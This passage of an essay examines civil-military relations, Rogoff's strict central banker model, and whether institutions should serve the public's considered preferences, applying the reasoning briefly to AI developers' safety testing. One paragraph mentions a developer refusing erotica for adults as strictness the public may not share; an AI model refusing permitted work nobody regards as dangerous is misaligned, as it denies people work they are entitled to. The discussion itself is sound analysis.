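Huntington's historical evidence is also weaker than his logic. He predicted that the United States could not build the forces it needed against the Soviet Union unless it became less liberal. As Classics of Strategy reports, Feaver replied that the country won the Cold War while becoming, if anything, more individualistic. Its officers also grew more political, and civilians kept interfering. Huntington also believed that isolation from civilian life after the Civil War had made American officers excellent professionals. The historian John Gates found in army records that between 1867 and 1897, 17% to 44% of officers on duty in army commands were serving in the settled East. Many others lived in cities such as Chicago and San Francisco. Separation may still help an army, but neither episode shows that an army needs as much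 separation as Huntington thought.

The duty to obey raises a moral problem too. Huntington admired the ideals of the German officers who plotted against Hitler, but wrote that they had forgotten that questions of war and peace were not theirs to decide. He allowed exceptions for illegal and immoral orders. Atkinson thinks these exceptions are so broad that little of the rule remains, and that Huntington overlooked half of a professional's duty. A lawyer serves her client, but she may not help him forge a will. On this view, an officer must also prevent civilians from misusing his skills. Companies that supply an army may claim the same duty, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

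### West Point and Main Street

Huntington ended his book by contrasting the village of Highland Falls, New York, with the United States Military Academy next door at West Point. On the village's main street he saw a bank, insurance offices and wooden churches that stood together by chance and shared no purpose. At the academy he saw neat lawns, grey stone and houses marked with the name and rank of each occupant. He called West Point "a bit of Sparta in the midst of Babylon" and said that America had more to learn from West Point than the reverse. He concluded that if civilians let soldiers keep to the military standard, nations might find "redemption and security in making that standard their own".

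This is a strange ending, because Huntington set out to explain how an army could obey a society whose values it did not share, and he finished by hoping that the society would adopt the army's values. Amitai Etzioni (1977), a sociologist, took the passage as proof that Huntington's premises were undemocratic, and linked it to Huntington's later complaint that America suffered from "an excess of democracy". Atkinson reads it more kindly. He argues that a country is strongest when its citizens are healthy and well educated, so a society that fully met its military needs would develop everyone's abilities. That conclusion is attractive, but Atkinson has to change much of Huntington's argument to reach it.

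The ending also weakens the case for separate standards. A surgeon can insist on sterile hands in the operating theatre without wanting her neighbours to scrub at home, because her authority comes from the needs of surgery. Likewise, if military discipline is right because of what battle demands, that justification doesn't extend to how a village is laid out. If the claim is instead that discipline is right for everyone, the army is no longer asking for room to do a special job, and it has to persuade the public like any other political movement.

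The more limited claim still has many supporters. An officers' handbook from NDU Press (2017) calls the differences between military and civilian life "both necessary and desirable", and quotes the Supreme Court's description of the military as a "specialized society". In *The Military and Society*, Simons (2024) mocks the idea that an army should mirror its country, asking whether 42% of soldiers ought to be obese.

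### Janowitz and the officer who understands politics

The sociologist Morris Janowitz replied in *The Professional Soldier* (1960) that an army cut off from society would be harder to hold to account and worse at its job. Atkinson summarises him as arguing that officers need civilian values alongside their own, or they will endanger civilian values and fail as defenders.

Nuclear weapons were central to Janowitz's reasoning. Suppose a patrol boat fires on a warship near a hostile coast. The captain can easily sink the boat, but whether that makes the captain's country safer depends on how the other government responds. A captain who has learned to leave politics to politicians may not consider that. Janowitz therefore wanted a "constabulary force" that was always ready to act, used as little force as possible, and aimed for workable relations between states instead of victory. Its officers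 would study politics from the academy onwards.

Larson (1974), in *Military professionalism and civil control*, contrasts Huntington's politically neutral profession, isolated from society, with Janowitz's politically sensitive one, integrated into it. A speaker in the Clements Center's *Panel Remarks* (2020) on educating army officers argued that Huntington's scheme gives nobody the job of connecting military force to political aims, because officers talk only about managing violence and statesmen only about the aims. The speaker thought that costly and disappointing campaigns in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya were a reason to take Janowitz more seriously. Those campaigns are suggestive evidence at best, since they had many other difficulties.

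Janowitz did not want soldiers to become civilians in uniform. In *Military Mission* (1960), an extract published by the Air & Space Forces Association, he described how technology was blurring the line between soldiers and civilians. Armies relied on civilian technicians, missiles endangered cities as much as regiments, and deterring wars forced generals to think about diplomacy. But he thought this change had limits, because someone has to keep fighting after the first exchange of missiles, a threat deters an enemy only if the army can carry it out, and people facing death need a leader with more than an engineer's outlook.

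Both men therefore accepted that battle requires some differences between soldiers and civilians. They disagreed about how many, and about whether those differences should extend to an officer's whole worldview. The army's own opinion is not enough to settle that, because people in any institution can come to see their customs as requirements.

### What officers and civilians believed in 1998

In 1998 and 1999, the Triangle Institute for Security Studies, a group of scholars from universities in North Carolina, surveyed about 4,900 Americans to measure the gap. It surveyed three groups: officers the services had marked out for advancement, influential civilians, and members of the general public. Feaver and the historian Richard Kohn edited the resulting book, *Soldiers and Civilians* (2001).

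One of the widest gaps was in party loyalty. About 64% of the officers called themselves Republicans and 8% Democrats, while neither party had nearly so large a lead among civilians. The job can hardly have required officers to be Republicans, because the political scientist Ole Holsti had found that only about a third of senior officers were in 1976. At least part of the gap came from who joined and stayed, and from how the parties had changed.

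Respondents also said how many American deaths they would accept in various missions. To stabilise a democratic government in Congo, the officers accepted about 280 on average, the influential civilians about 480 and the general public nearly 6,900. To defend Taiwan against China, the averages were much closer, at roughly 17,400, 17,600 and 20,200. A few enormous answers can pull up an average, so the public's figure for Congo may overstate what a typical person would accept. Still, the officers accepted fewer deaths than the public did, especially in the mission far from national defence. That fits Huntington's expectation that pessimistic officers would be slow to recommend war. The answers do not show whether the officers knew more about how such missions go or simply thought Congo less worth dying for.

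Other answers did not fit well with objective control. Around half of the officers thought that military leaders should insist on matters such as an exit strategy rather than merely advise on them. Most also shared the hope on Huntington's last page, agreeing that civilian society would be better off if it adopted more of the military's values. Feaver and Kohn did not consider the gap a crisis, but they worried that it could produce distrust.

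Researchers have had trouble showing that the gap serves a function. Atkinson cites a later survey by Darrell Driver, which found that American officers do not generally hold the conservative beliefs Huntington described. Atkinson replies on Huntington's behalf that officers might need those beliefs even if they lack them. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because no finding about whether officers hold the beliefs would count against it.

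About three-quarters of the officers in the survey opposed letting gay men and lesbians serve openly, while most civilians favoured it. This disagreement was easier to test because the officers' position depended on a specific prediction about what would happen to an army that changed its rule.

### The ban on openly gay service members

Bill Clinton promised during his 1992 campaign to end the ban on gay people in the armed forces. According to E-International Relations' *Fighting the Experts*, he saw the issue as a matter of tolerance, and the force of the officers' resistance surprised the White House. According to the essay, the doctrine of objective control helped officers justify that resistance, because they could describe who serves as a professional matter in which civilians were meddling.

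The compromise of 1993 became known as "don't ask, don't tell". Gay people could serve if they kept quiet about it, and the services would discharge those who did not. Congress justified this on functional grounds, writing into the law that open service would create "an unacceptable risk to the high standards of morale, good order and discipline". The argument was that many heterosexual soldiers would dislike or distrust a gay comrade, which would weaken the bonds within small units and make those units fight badly.

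RAND, a policy institute, examined those steps for the Pentagon in 1993. It separated social cohesion (how much the members of a group like one another) from task cohesion (how committed they are to a shared goal). Performance depended mainly on task cohesion, so soldiers could dislike a comrade and still fight well beside him. RAND concluded that sexual orientation was "not germane" to who should serve, but the ban remained in place.

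Some defenders of the ban had reasons other than unit cohesion. Charles Moskos, a military sociologist who helped design the policy, later told the historian Nathaniel Frank that he did not care about cohesion. He was defending the privacy of soldiers who did not want to share showers with gay people. Privacy is a real interest, but the public can weigh it against fairness without military expertise. When supporters of the ban spoke of cohesion instead, they turned a question of values into a question of fact on which officers were the recognised authorities.

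The rule also reduced the military strength it was meant to protect. The services discharged more than 13,000 people under it. In 2005, when the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that over 300 of those discharged by then had skills in important languages such as Arabic, Farsi and Korean.

### What troops predicted and what they had experienced

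In 2010, Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered a review of what repealing "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" would do. Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, and General Carter Ham led it. They sent a survey to nearly 400,000 service members and received 115,052 replies, a response rate of about 28%. They asked what the troops expected to happen and what they had already experienced. They did not ask whether the troops wanted repeal, because Gates did not want a referendum within the military on a decision that belonged to Congress.

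About 70% of respondents predicted that having an openly gay colleague would have a positive effect, a mixed effect or no effect on their unit's ability to "work together to get the job done". Opponents of repeal objected that this figure included people who expected both good and harm. The other 30% expected a negative effect, and that share was much higher in the combat units whose judgement people were most inclined to trust.

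However, 69% of service members said they had already worked in a unit with someone they believed to be gay. The review asked them how well that unit had worked together.

| Group | Expected a negative effect from open service | Had served with someone they believed gay, and rated the unit's teamwork as poor |
|---|---|---|
| All service members | 30% | 8% |
| Army combat units | 48% | 11% |
| Marine combat units | 58% | 16% |

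The comparison is imperfect, because suspecting that a colleague is gay differs from hearing him say so. But the gap between what troops feared and what they experienced was widest in the units with the strongest fears. The review rated repeal as a low risk to military effectiveness. General James Amos, who commanded the Marine Corps, was unconvinced and warned that distraction in combat could get Marines killed. Congress voted for repeal in December 2010, and the ban ended in September 2011.

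### Readiness after repeal

In 2009, more than a thousand retired generals and admirals signed a statement that repealing the ban on openly gay people serving in the US military would "eventually break the All-Volunteer Force". A year after the ban ended, Aaron Belkin and colleagues assessed whether repeal had done harm in *One Year Out* (2012). They compared surveys from before and after repeal, visited units, and interviewed serving personnel and known opponents of the change. They found no overall harm to readiness, recruitment, retention, cohesion or morale.

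The study came from the Palm Center, an institute that had argued for repeal, and a year is a short time. But several of its researchers taught at military academies, and opponents had every reason to publicise any unit that had fallen apart. Amos himself told the Associated Press in November 2011 that the change had been a "non-event". Britain had a similar experience. In a 1996 survey, about two-thirds of the men in its forces said they would not willingly serve alongside gay colleagues, but there was no wave of resignations when the government lifted the ban in 2000.

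### An institution as judge of its own needs

The officers knew far more about military life than the civilians who disagreed with them, so their mistake is hard to attribute to ignorance of it. But they were making predictions about open service, which the ban had kept them from seeing because anyone who served openly lost his job. Similarly, a ferry company that never sails in waves above three and a half metres can't learn from its own crossings whether four metres is safe. Evidence about open service had to come from foreign armies, outside researchers, and a survey that separated what soldiers feared from what they had seen.

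Deference to the military made the error last longer. If courts and legislators are reluctant to question anything an army calls a military necessity, officers have a reason to describe their moral objections that way, and may come to believe it themselves. An outsider can ask them how the predicted harm would occur and what evidence would change their minds. Defenders of the ban had explained the harm clearly enough for RAND to test it, but they had no obligation to accept the result.

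A follower of Huntington has good answers to some of this. One false claim about military need does not show that all such claims are false, and a platoon under fire still cannot vote on its orders. Huntington's theory also did not require the ban. If anything, officers who put the group before personal feeling should expect a soldier to work with comrades he dislikes. The profession was not united either, since Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2010 that he favoured repeal. Once Congress had decided, the officers who had opposed the change carried it out, as objective control requires.

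The officers' obedience mattered because it did not depend on who was right about cohesion. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver wrote that civilians have a "right to be wrong". Officers may advise against a decision, but they must carry it out even if they know better. A public may have good reasons to hand some decisions to people who fear a danger more than it does, as long as it keeps the final control Dahl insisted on.

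## Why a public may gain from an agent stricter than itself

People who delegate a decision usually do best to choose someone who wants what they want. Political scientists who study how legislatures delegate to agencies call this the ally principle. The agent will learn things that the people who appointed him do not know, and he will often act unsupervised. If he shares their preferences, they can safely leave him alone, because he will decide much as they would have. Islanders choosing a harbour master would look for someone who minds a drowning, and a missed funeral, about as much as they do.

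In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), the economist Kenneth Rogoff showed that a society can sometimes be better off, by its own values, if it appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Huntington thought officers needed a pessimistic outlook to do their job well, whereas Rogoff's banker may have no special insight and is useful because other people can predict what he will do.

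### A ferry that waits for latecomers

Suppose the ferry is due to leave at six. On most evenings a few passengers are still running down the quay at that time. Waiting five minutes barely inconveniences those on board and saves the latecomers a night on the mainland, so a captain who weighs everyone's interests as the islanders do will wait. Passengers notice and start arriving at five past. Some are now later still, and waiting another five minutes for them seems just as reasonable. This continues until the delay is annoying enough that the captain won't wait any longer. The ferry then leaves at a quarter past six every evening, and as many people miss it as before.

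Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out later. The captain had the right values and knew all the facts, and each evening's decision made sense given when people had arrived. A captain who hated lateness more than the islanders do would leave at two minutes past, and people would learn to come on time. That captain would still have to care about more than the timetable, or would also sail without the ambulance.

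Central banks have a similar problem. Workers and firms agree wages for the year ahead, based on the inflation they expect. Once wages are fixed, unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper, and firms hire more people. A government that wants more jobs will be tempted to allow it. Workers expect this, so they ask for higher wages at the start, and the country gets inflation without any extra jobs.

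Rogoff's 1986 paper *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems* describes how a strict central banker helps. Congress may sincerely complain that he is keeping interest rates too high, since wages are already fixed and more inflation would help. It will reappoint him anyway, because people who know he will be in charge next year expect less inflation and settle for smaller wage rises.

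### How strict the banker should be

A simple version of Rogoff's model gives an answer. People first form an expectation of inflation, πᵉ. Then a shock, ε, such as a jump in oil prices, pushes output up or down. The banker sees the shock and chooses inflation, π. Output, *y*, measured from its normal level, is

*y* = π − πᵉ + ε

so inflation raises output only if it is higher than people expected. The public's loss is

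π² + λ(*y* − *k*)²

where the ideal inflation rate is zero, *k* is how far above normal the public would like output to be, and λ is how much it cares about output compared with inflation. The temptation comes from *k*. If taxes discourage people from working, for example, normal output is lower than the public would like.

The public appoints a banker who has the same loss function but uses his own weight, *b*, in place of λ. A smaller *b* means a stricter banker. Taking πᵉ and ε as given, he minimises his loss by choosing

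π = *b*(πᵉ + *k* − ε) / (1 + *b*)

Shocks average zero, and people forecast correctly on average, so expected inflation has to satisfy πᵉ = *b*(πᵉ + *k*) / (1 + *b*). That gives

πᵉ = *bk*

Actual inflation is then *bk* − *b*ε / (1 + *b*), and output is ε / (1 + *b*). If σ² is the variance of the shocks, putting these into the public's loss function gives an expected loss of

*b*²*k*² + (*b* / (1 + *b*))²σ² + λ[σ² / (1 + *b*)² + *k*²]

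The first term is the public's loss from expected inflation. The second is its loss from variation in inflation as the banker responds to shocks. The bracket contains the loss from variation in output and a permanent loss because output never averages *k*. No banker can remove that permanent loss, because nobody can surprise people on average.

Let λ = 1 and *k* = 2. The table gives the public's expected loss under four bankers, first with small shocks and then with larger ones.

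| Banker's weight on output, *b* | Loss if σ² = 1 | Loss if σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the public's own weight) | 8.50 | 10.00 |
| 0.31 | 5.02 | 6.94 |
| 0.15 | 4.86 | 7.18 |
| 0 (cares only about inflation) | 5.00 | 8.00 |

When shocks are small, the banker who shares the public's values does worst. Inflation averages 2 under him, which adds 4.00 to the public's loss and brings no benefit. Under a banker with *b* = 0.15, inflation averages 0.3 and adds only 0.09. He lets output vary more, which raises that part of the loss from 0.25 to 0.76, but this increase is much smaller than the reduction in the loss from average inflation. Setting *b* = 0 would remove the remaining 0.09, but output would then take the full force of every shock. A moderately strict banker therefore serves the public better than one who shares its values or one with *b* = 0. In his abstract, Rogoff describes the ideal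 agent's weight on inflation as "large, but finite".

The larger the shocks, the less strict the agent should be. The best *b* is about 0.14 when σ² is 1 and about 0.31 when σ² is 4. If σ² is above 8, a banker who cares only about inflation does worse than one who shares the public's weight. Rogoff gives the example of a country that suddenly has to prepare for war and could raise money by letting inflation reduce the value of its debts. A banker who kept prices steady would deny the country that money when it badly needed it.

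If *k* is zero, there is no temptation to surprise anyone, so the ally principle holds again and the best banker has the same weight as the public. If there were temptation but no shocks, the absolutist would be best, since there would never be a good reason to make an exception. How strict an agent should be depends on how strong the temptation is compared with how often something happens that nobody planned for.

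### Contracts and overrides

If the banker could make a promise about inflation that everyone believed, the loss in the small-shock case would be 4.50, lower than any banker in the table can achieve. Economists have looked for ways to reach that lower loss without appointing someone whose values differ from the public's.

Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, proposed tying the banker's rewards to actual inflation. In the example, a banker who shares the public's weight but loses 4 for every point of inflation no longer has a reason to surprise people with inflation. Expected inflation falls to zero, he still responds to shocks as the public would like, and the loss is 4.50. Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* reaches the same result by changing the banker's target instead of his pay. A banker told to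 aim for inflation of −2 will overshoot by exactly 2 on average, so average inflation is zero.

Both schemes need an enforcer, and the obvious one is the government, which has the same temptation. A minister who would welcome some extra inflation before an election is unlikely to punish the banker for it. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, also show that a strict banker can still be worth having alongside contracts and targets. In their model, wage setters learn something about a shock before they agree wages, so the temptation changes from year to year, and the government cannot write a contract that covers every case.

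Susanne Lohmann's 1992 proposal keeps the strict banker but lets the government dismiss him, at some loss to itself. In ordinary years the loss would outweigh the gain from dismissing him, so the banker sets policy as he likes. After a shock of −3, a banker with *b* = 0.15 would let output fall by 2.6, while one with the public's weight would let it fall by 1.5. If that difference matters enough for the government to accept the loss, the banker will give way before he is dismissed. The loss has to be large enough to deter a minister who wants a boom before an election, but small enough that he would accept it in an emergency.

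Fischer (1995), in *The Unending Search for Monetary Salvation*, distinguishes a central bank's goal independence, which is freedom to choose the aim, from its instrument independence, which is freedom to choose how to reach it. Rogoff's banker has both, because he acts on his own view of how bad inflation is. Fischer concluded that a central bank should have only instrument independence and should answer to elected officials for the results. Huntington wanted a similar division between governments and officers. Fischer also thought that contact with elected officials would stop central bankers, who "tend to lead sheltered lives", from becoming too strict.

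### Independence and inflation in practice

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen industrial countries from 1955 to 1988, the period given in the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* (2010). Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. Alesina and Summers found little sign that political control affected the level or variability of growth or unemployment.

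The first result fits Rogoff's argument. The second fits less well, because a stricter banker should let output vary more. The shocks may have been small, or legal independence may be a poor measure of strictness. The British economist Charles Goodhart pointed out that Russia's central bank was independent of the executive but had no duty to keep prices stable, and that including it would have blown the correlation "into bits". An independent banker who likes inflation gives the public none of the benefit in the table.

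Adam Posen, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, objected that central bank independence and low inflation might have a common cause. Some economists had suggested that a country whose people dislike inflation, perhaps because they remember a hyperinflation, will both keep inflation low and set up an independent central bank. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, pointed to a narrower group, banks and other financial firms. He argued that they lose from inflation, are well placed to lobby, and protect the central bank when its policies hurt. He described them as more committed to stable prices "than is the median voter".

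To test this, Posen built an index of how effectively the financial sector could oppose inflation. A country scored higher if its banks could combine lending with businesses such as securities or insurance, if someone other than the central bank supervised them, and if it had a federal constitution. It scored lower if its legislature was split among many parties. Across 17 industrial countries from 1950 to 1989, the index predicted both central bank independence and low inflation. Once he controlled for the index, independence no longer predicted inflation. He found a similar though weaker pattern when he added 15 developing countries.

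Posen's index measures the structure of banking and politics, not what bankers wanted or did, so other explanations remain possible; federal countries may differ from centralised ones in many ways that affect prices. But Posen also reports a finding that challenges Rogoff's account more directly. If people believe a strict banker, they should lower their wage demands quickly, and fewer of them should lose their jobs as inflation comes down. Several studies found that job losses were no smaller where central banks were more independent, and apparently larger. If so, whether "the public" gains from lower inflation depends on how one weighs the people who lost their jobs.

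Fischer replied that unless laws make no difference at all, anyone who wants lower inflation should still support independence. In a more recent IMF paper, *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) examined 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies since 2000. Inflation was higher and more volatile under governors appointed for political reasons, and professional forecasters tended to expect those governors to be softer on inflation. This gives Fischer some support, and it comes closer to Rogoff's mechanism than an index of laws does because it concerns what people expect of a particular person. It is still a correlation, and a government that installs a loyal governor may already have been heading for inflation.

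A study on the European Central Bank's blog claims to show that greater central bank independence causes greater credibility. According to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), the study measured credibility by how close inflation came to official targets, and found that a reform of average size raised it by 6% after ten years. The gain is modest, and the ECB has an obvious interest in the subject.

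Legal protection does not always hold either. *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, published by SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, cites a study of 118 central banks in the 2010s. In an average year, about 10% came under political pressure, including some with strong legal independence. Governments that have given up control by law may also try to regain it by choosing the governor. This evidence suggests that a strict agent can help, but that he needs allies powerful enough to keep him in office when his strictness hurts.

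### Cutting corners at each deadline

Rogoff wrote about money, so applying his argument to safety takes some care. Suppose an AI developer announces that it tests every new model for six weeks before release. Its managers value safety exactly as the public does. As a launch approaches, they work out that stopping after four weeks would add only a little risk and put the model on sale two weeks before rivals expect it. This may be a good trade by the public's own values, so they stop testing early.

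Rivals then learn to expect four-week tests and shorten their own, and the sales team promises customers earlier dates. At the next launch, a four-week test no longer puts the company ahead of anyone, and the managers have the same reasons to stop after three. The company ends up with more risk and no bigger lead, just as the country ended up with inflation and no more jobs. An organisation that values safety as much as the public does will therefore cut corners at each deadline, which leaves the public worse off than if it had not.

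A test director who cares somewhat more about the risk than the public does would hold out for close to six weeks of testing, and everyone would plan around that. But he should not insist on six weeks in every case. If the company discovers a dangerous flaw in the model already in use, and the new model fixes it, insisting on the full six weeks would leave people exposed to the flaw for longer.

This argument holds only if the benefit of cutting a test comes from surprise. If a shorter test gets a useful medical tool to patients two weeks sooner, they benefit whether or not anyone expected it. Managers who share the public's values would then be making a trade the public approves of, and a stricter director would overrule it. But the managers may not share those values and may care mainly about revenue, in which case the public first needs an ally who does share them.

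A public gains from a stricter agent only if both want the same thing and differ only in how much weight they give it. This is largely true of inflation. The Bank of England's *Public attitudes about inflation* reports that when people are asked whether price stability is a very important issue, typically 75% to 95% say it is. Most people presumably also want AI models not to help build weapons. It is less clear that they share an aim with a developer that refuses to write erotica for adults. People gain nothing from an agent that is especially strict about something they do not regard as a danger.

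People must also be able to see what the agent does, since his strictness only helps if it changes what they expect. Inflation figures come out every month, but one of Rogoff's critics, Matthew Canzoneri, still objected that the public can never be certain of a banker's preferences. Rogoff answered that the public can judge a banker by his career, his friends and his past statements, as it does with politicians. Safety is harder to observe than inflation, because a developer may go years without a disaster whether or not it halves its testing. If rivals cannot tell a strict test director from a lax one, they have no reason to plan around the strict one. Publishing how long each test took would help more than publishing a record of no accidents.

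### A strict agent inside a private firm

In Rogoff's account, a legislature picks the strict banker and can decline to reappoint him. A company picks its own safety director without involving the public. The owners may want someone less strict than the public would choose, or someone strict for the sake of appearances.

Even a sincere appointment may not last. Rogoff took seriously the objection that a central bank is a "mere veil" for the government, which will overrule it as soon as they really disagree. He answered that legislatures are slow because they hold hearings and debates, and members whose voters gain from low inflation can delay a change in the law. A company's board, by contrast, can overrule its safety director in an afternoon. It could make this harder by giving safety staff long fixed terms, or by handing the decision to an outside body that it cannot dismiss, though few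 boards would welcome either while racing to release a product.

Competition creates a further difficulty, because a strict AI developer can lose its customers to a looser one. Rogoff assumed that a government has a monopoly over its currency, so people cannot easily escape a strict banker. In a footnote, he suggests that competition between currencies would reduce inflation, because people suffer when the currency they hold loses value and so have a reason to move to a sounder one. Someone who switches to a less cautious AI model, by contrast, may get a more useful product while strangers bear most of the added risk, so competition can push standards down. A regulator whose rules bound every developer would be closer to Rogoff's banker, because customers could not avoid it by switching developers and elected politicians would choose who ran it.

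## The case for serving what people would want on reflection

The middle position in this debate is that an organisation should answer to the public's considered preferences rather than its expressed ones. The public decides the organisation's aims and how much each one matters, but the organisation may overrule what people ask for today. For example, a public that followed Rogoff's reasoning would probably choose his strict central banker, but might still complain about him whenever interest rates rose. On this view, the central bank should act on the choice people would make after following the reasoning, despite their complaints.

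It is hard to find out what the public would want on reflection. Robert Goodin looks for it among a person's other preferences, Mark Sagoff in the judgements people make as citizens, and Philip Kitcher in an ideal conversation that nobody could hold.

### Goodin on preferences that should not count

Some of people's preferences are cruel or foolish, and a theory that simply adds up preferences has to count those too. The usual remedy is to give people rights, which forbid certain results however many people want them. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, proposed leaving some preferences out of the count from the start. He thought the person's own preferences could often justify this, without appeal to anyone else's idea of the good.

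A passenger who wants to sail because she wrongly thinks the storm has passed is choosing against her own wish to arrive alive. If a smoker wishes he did not want cigarettes, ignoring his craving respects his own view of it. Goodin also accepted the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's bolder argument about a driver who knows the risks and still refuses to wear a seat belt. Dworkin argued that the driver's plans and commitments depend on his staying healthy, so in a sense he wants the belt without admitting it.

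Other arguments concern how people treat one another. Neighbours may each give up the wish to meddle in the others' lives if the others do the same. The economist John Harsanyi held that we count other people's wishes out of sympathy for them, and that sympathy gives us no reason to count a sadist's wish to see someone suffer.

Some of these arguments require much more trust than others. Anyone can tell the passenger about the storm and see whether she changes her mind. The driver refused the belt knowing all the facts, and nothing he says next will count against the claim that he wants it. Most people's plans contain some inconsistency, so someone who wants to overrule a person can usually find one.

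Goodin thought that people often set aside their selfish preferences without help when they decide something together. He cited anthropologists who had watched Thai villagers vote on public works. The villagers' votes differed substantially from what they had said beforehand, because the good of the community counted for more as the discussion went on. If this is common, an organisation will learn more about what people would want on reflection by holding a meeting than by running a poll.

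### Sagoff's students and the ski resort

In *The Allocation and Distribution of Resources*, a chapter of *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), Sagoff, who taught environmental ethics, described a discussion with students who had read a Supreme Court case about Mineral King, a nearly wild valley in the middle of Sequoia National Park. The US Forest Service had decided to lease the valley to Disney for a $35 million ski resort. Few of the students would have gone there to hike and many more would have gone to ski, but almost all of them thought the government was wrong to approve the resort.

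Sagoff concluded that people want things as consumers but judge policies as citizens, and that a public body should act on their judgments as citizens. A study of what the students would pay for lift tickets would have missed their objection. According to Resources' *Environmental economics not dead but thriving*, the economist Raymond Kopp replied that preferences can include ethical concerns. An economist could then count the students' objection alongside their wish to ski, though she would have to decide how much weight to give each.

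A citizen may also oppose protection. For example, a voter with no interest in skiing might support the resort because a nearby town needs the jobs.

Sagoff doesn't entirely fit the middle position because, according to *Environmental economics an epitaph* in Resources, he accuses economists of paternalism and of replacing people's actual choices with hypothetical ones. His students had reached their judgement about the valley themselves.

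### A car that would sacrifice its passenger

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, found a similar split where lives were at stake. In six online surveys, they asked Americans about a driverless car that must either run over pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on the number of pedestrians saved, and in the second survey only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save just one.

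The researchers then asked people to imagine riding with a family member and rate how likely they would be to buy such a car, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 19 for a car that would sacrifice its passengers and only 50 for one that would always protect them. In another survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for other people to own, and 33 as a car to buy themselves.

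A manufacturer that sold only cars that put their passengers' safety first would give its users what they wanted to buy. But its standard would be looser than the one those users consider morally right, and pedestrians would bear the extra risk.

The usual solution is a law that binds everyone. Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, although Sagoff's account implies that these people should have welcomed such a law as citizens. In the final survey, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

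The same kind of respondent answered differently when asked about morality, shopping and law. The surveys don't show that people had thought harder or knew more when they answered about morality, so the moral answer isn't necessarily the considered one.

Bonnefon and colleagues also warned that enforcing the moral answer could lead to more deaths. Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars would prevent 900 of them. If the sacrifice rule saved ten more people a year but put off enough buyers to delay the cars by a year, it would take 90 years to make up for the 900 deaths the delay caused. But the survey asked about a new and hypothetical product, and the researchers cautioned that the respondents' reluctance to buy might not last.

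### Kitcher's ideal conversation

Kitcher's test departs further from people's existing opinions. According to Brown's review of *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), Kitcher would have us accept an ethical conclusion if and only if the participants in an ideal conversation would endorse it. The participants would include all human beings, present and future. They would engage fully with one another's points of view and aim to give everyone a serious and equal chance of a worthwhile life.

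According to Henry Richardson, another reviewer, Kitcher wanted to avoid both a science answerable only to its own standards and "vulgar democracy", meaning unconstrained majority rule by untutored citizens. Like Dahl, Kitcher trusts experts on facts but not on values. His test also covers how much evidence scientists need before they accept a claim. Schroeder would use the public's values to decide that, while Kitcher would ask what the ideal conversation would settle on.

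This suits imposed risks well, because the conversation includes the people whom markets and elections leave out, such as the lifeboat crew and people not yet born who may live with the results of a dangerous technology. But nobody can hold this conversation, so somebody has to estimate what its participants would conclude. Brown complains that Kitcher seems content with rule by an elite if it comes close to the right answer. John Dewey, the philosopher Kitcher claims to follow, would have preferred real public discussion even if it strayed from the ideal result. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, goes further and argues that we have no reason to adopt the ideal at all.

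### Germany's rule against choosing victims by age

In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission to write ethical rules for driverless cars. A former constitutional judge led its fourteen members, who included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the head of a consumer federation. The ninth of its twenty rules prohibits any distinction between potential victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017). It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though under the rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The government adopted an action plan to implement the rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

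The ban on using age went against the largest collection of public opinion on the subject. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by website visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor saw a car about to crash and chose which of two groups it should spare. Visitors choosing between young and old characters spared the young about three times in four, a difference in probability of 0.49.

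The German rule is stricter about unequal treatment than the rule the majority favours, but it puts children in more danger and pensioners in less.

The visitors also showed weaker but clear preferences for athletes over overweight people and for executives over homeless people. Anyone who wants the majority to decide about age has to explain why it should not decide about homelessness too. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge explained the ban by saying that human dignity is inviolable. He was appealing to a right, which holds regardless of what people would want on reflection.

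An appeal to considered preferences might lead to the opposite rule. Someone who did not know how old she would be when she encountered such a car might choose to spare the young, because that would improve her chances of a long life. A defender of the middle position would have to accept that rule if most people chose it on reflection, or admit that some limits do not depend on preferences of any kind.

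But the commission may have been closer to public opinion than the website's 40 million responses suggest. Visitors to the site were self-selected, and they had to choose one group or the other. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this forced choice produced the apparent preference for treating people unequally. When people could choose to have the car treat everyone equally, as the commission recommended, most did, though some may have done so to avoid an unpleasant choice.

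### A floor under people's preferences

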